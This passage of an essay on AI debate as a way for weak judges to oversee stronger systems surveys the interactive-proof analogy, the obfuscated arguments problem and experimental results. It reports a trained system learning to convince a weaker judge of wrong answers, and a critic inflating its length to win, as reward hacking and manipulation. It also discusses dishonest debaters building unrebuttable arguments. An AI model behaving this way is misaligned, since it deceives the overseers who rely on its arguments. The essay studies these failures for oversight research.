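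Debaters in this contest differ from expert witnesses in some useful ways. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since both systems may give the same answer. A debater who abandons one argument for another loses, and refuting a single point is enough to defeat an opponent. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this suits some arguments better than others. If a case rests on ten weak pieces of evidence, showing that one is doubtful hardly refutes it, so debaters would also have to say how confident they are in each.

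### The analogy with interactive proofs

Computer scientists can say precisely how much the rivalry adds, at least for an ideal judge. Suppose he can only do calculations whose length grows moderately as the questions get bigger ("polynomial time"). The yes/no questions he can settle alone form a class called P. If one adviser can give him a proof to check, he can confirm any true answer in a class called NP, which includes questions like whether a large number has a factor below some limit. With two advisers, one making a statement and the other replying, Alice can win if:

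∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

This means that Alice can make a statement *x* that leads the judge *H* to accept her answer to the question *q*, whatever reply *y* Bob gives. Each further round adds another statement or reply. If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer to any question in PSPACE. This class contains the questions that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation took.

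The argument resembles work on interactive proofs, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover he doesn't trust. The man who couldn't tell red from green was such a verifier, and his friend couldn't cheat because she didn't know how his coin had landed. In a debate, the judge relies on a rival expert rather than a coin to guard against cheating. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person who questions a single AI adviser.

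Irving and colleagues stress that the comparison with complexity classes is only an analogy. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a human judge may reject a true statement because it conflicts with what he already believes. They thought only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he always knew which half was wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that an honest debater may not know where the error is. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains, a dishonest debater can build a long, complicated argument that the honest one can't rebut simply and concisely. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

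For example, an inventor has a 1,000-step calculation that seems to show his machine will run forever without fuel. A physicist knows that it can't, because it would have to create energy from nothing, but she doesn't know which step is wrong. The inventor may not know either. If the judge asks her to name the faulty half of the calculation, then the faulty quarter, and so on, she has to guess about ten times, and her chance of reaching the bad step is about 1 in 1,000.

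If she only insisted that there was a mistake somewhere, the judge couldn't tell her apart from a dishonest critic who said the same about a sound calculation. Appealing to the conservation of energy would persuade a judge who already accepts the principle, but one who doesn't would need some reason to believe her about it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a partial solution. It describes debates that the honest side can win with a limited amount of computing, whatever strategy the dishonest side uses. This helps with questions that the honest side can work through step by step within that limit. It doesn't help the physicist if she can find the inventor's mistake only by searching a calculation that is too long for her to get through.

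### Experiments in which the debaters know more

Researchers have often tested debate by letting the debaters see something that the judge can't. In the original paper on debate, the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9%, or to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and stick to it. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

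In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The AI debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 88% after a debate, and 78% with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. AI judges scored 48% without help, 76% with debate and 54% with a single adviser.

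The judges could rely on some of what they read because software marked every quotation that really came from the story. Khan and colleagues admit that without these marks, a lying debater could have made up another story in which the wrong answer was right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate again did better than a single adviser, but not clearly better than letting the AI judge answer without help. Doing better than a single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy, so it is weak evidence that debate is useful.

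Two later studies measured human judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it. The AI advisers could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. When a single adviser argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right, only 49% of them stayed right. The sceptics improved as much from debate as the others did, which is some evidence against the worry that people only believe what they want to hear.

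*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden text. The debates concerned little-known developments such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

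This gain is less impressive than it looks. The judges in the debate group started below 50%, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for having a false belief about the topic. Guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The debates may therefore have weakened false beliefs more than they helped judges identify the truth. The group with a single adviser started at about 50%, so it could not improve in this way.

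Judges did better when the researchers combined their votes. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. In panels of copies of one AI system, discussion could reduce accuracy, because judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Experiments in which the judge sees everything

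In most of these experiments the debaters had information the judge lacked, which came from a hidden image, a story, some sources or an AI system's training. The judge might have done just as well if given that information without a debate. To test whether debate also helps when the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning, researchers need to show the judge the whole problem. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* included such tasks, and debate helped little or not at all on them.

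Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also let the judge see everything in their tests on programming problems and visual puzzles. One AI system proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed and explained why, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was right. Because the critic could agree, neither had to defend a falsehood. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak systems, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher on a 100-point measure with the critic than with the proposer alone. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference.

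Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a good critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked less once there was a critic and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense, because a judge who takes the critic's word has delegated the judgement again.

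The back-and-forth also seemed to matter very little. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges did about as well with just the proposed solution and the critic's first response. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which the strongest alternative to debate was to let two advisers each argue one side without answering each other. A patient may therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from an independent criticism of each doctor's advice, without watching the doctors argue.

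Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI system to solve maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The system learnt to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained a critic to attack the solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The system's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers instead rewarded the system for matching the known answers.

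The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think that without a limit like this, training by debate will probably teach the systems to manipulate the judge. But an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

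Both of these studies used AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people. The experiments with human judges were the ones where the debaters knew more than the judges. So there is reasonable evidence that debate helps people when one side can show them a fact they didn't have, but much less evidence that it helps them follow reasoning they couldn't have done themselves.

### When argument favours truth

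Khan and colleagues rated their debaters the way chess players are rated, with points that predict how often one will beat another. If arguing for the true answer were worth 100 points, the true answer would win 64% of debates between equally skilled opponents, but only 36% if the liar were 200 points more skilled. Whether the true answer usually wins therefore depends on how this advantage compares with the difference in skill.

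The experiments keep the difference in skill between the two sides small, usually by having copies of the same AI system argue against each other. Courts can't do this, and a rich company may hire a far better witness than the person suing it can. Even an equal contest can go wrong if the honest side argues badly. When human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had picked weak quotations.

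When a judge hears only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser can make the judge less accurate. When Khan and colleagues made their AI systems more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems arguing alone were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths when listeners started with little confidence. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. This suggests that some of truth's advantage comes from what the listener already knows, and a novice knows little. AI systems that are more persuasive than debate champions are therefore especially dangerous to a novice who hears only one of them.

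The honest side has the largest advantage when it can produce something the judge can check, such as a receipt, a verified quotation, an input that makes a program fail, or the factorization 95 = 5 × 19. Its advantage shrinks when the dispute depends on a judgement that only an expert could make, because the judge then has little to judge by except how well each side argues.

Instead of staging a debate, the man with two doctors could ask them to discuss his case and list what they agree and disagree about, as English civil courts can order opposing experts to do. They might agree that he is likely to live as long with either treatment, that surgery more often leaves men leaking urine, and that radiation more often causes bowel trouble. If they disagree about which of these problems is worse, he is a better judge of that than either of them. If they disagree about how common the problems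 are, he can ask each for the figures. But if the urologist says something about his scan makes radiation riskier for him, and the radiation oncologist says it doesn't, their disagreement has narrowed to a point he can't check.
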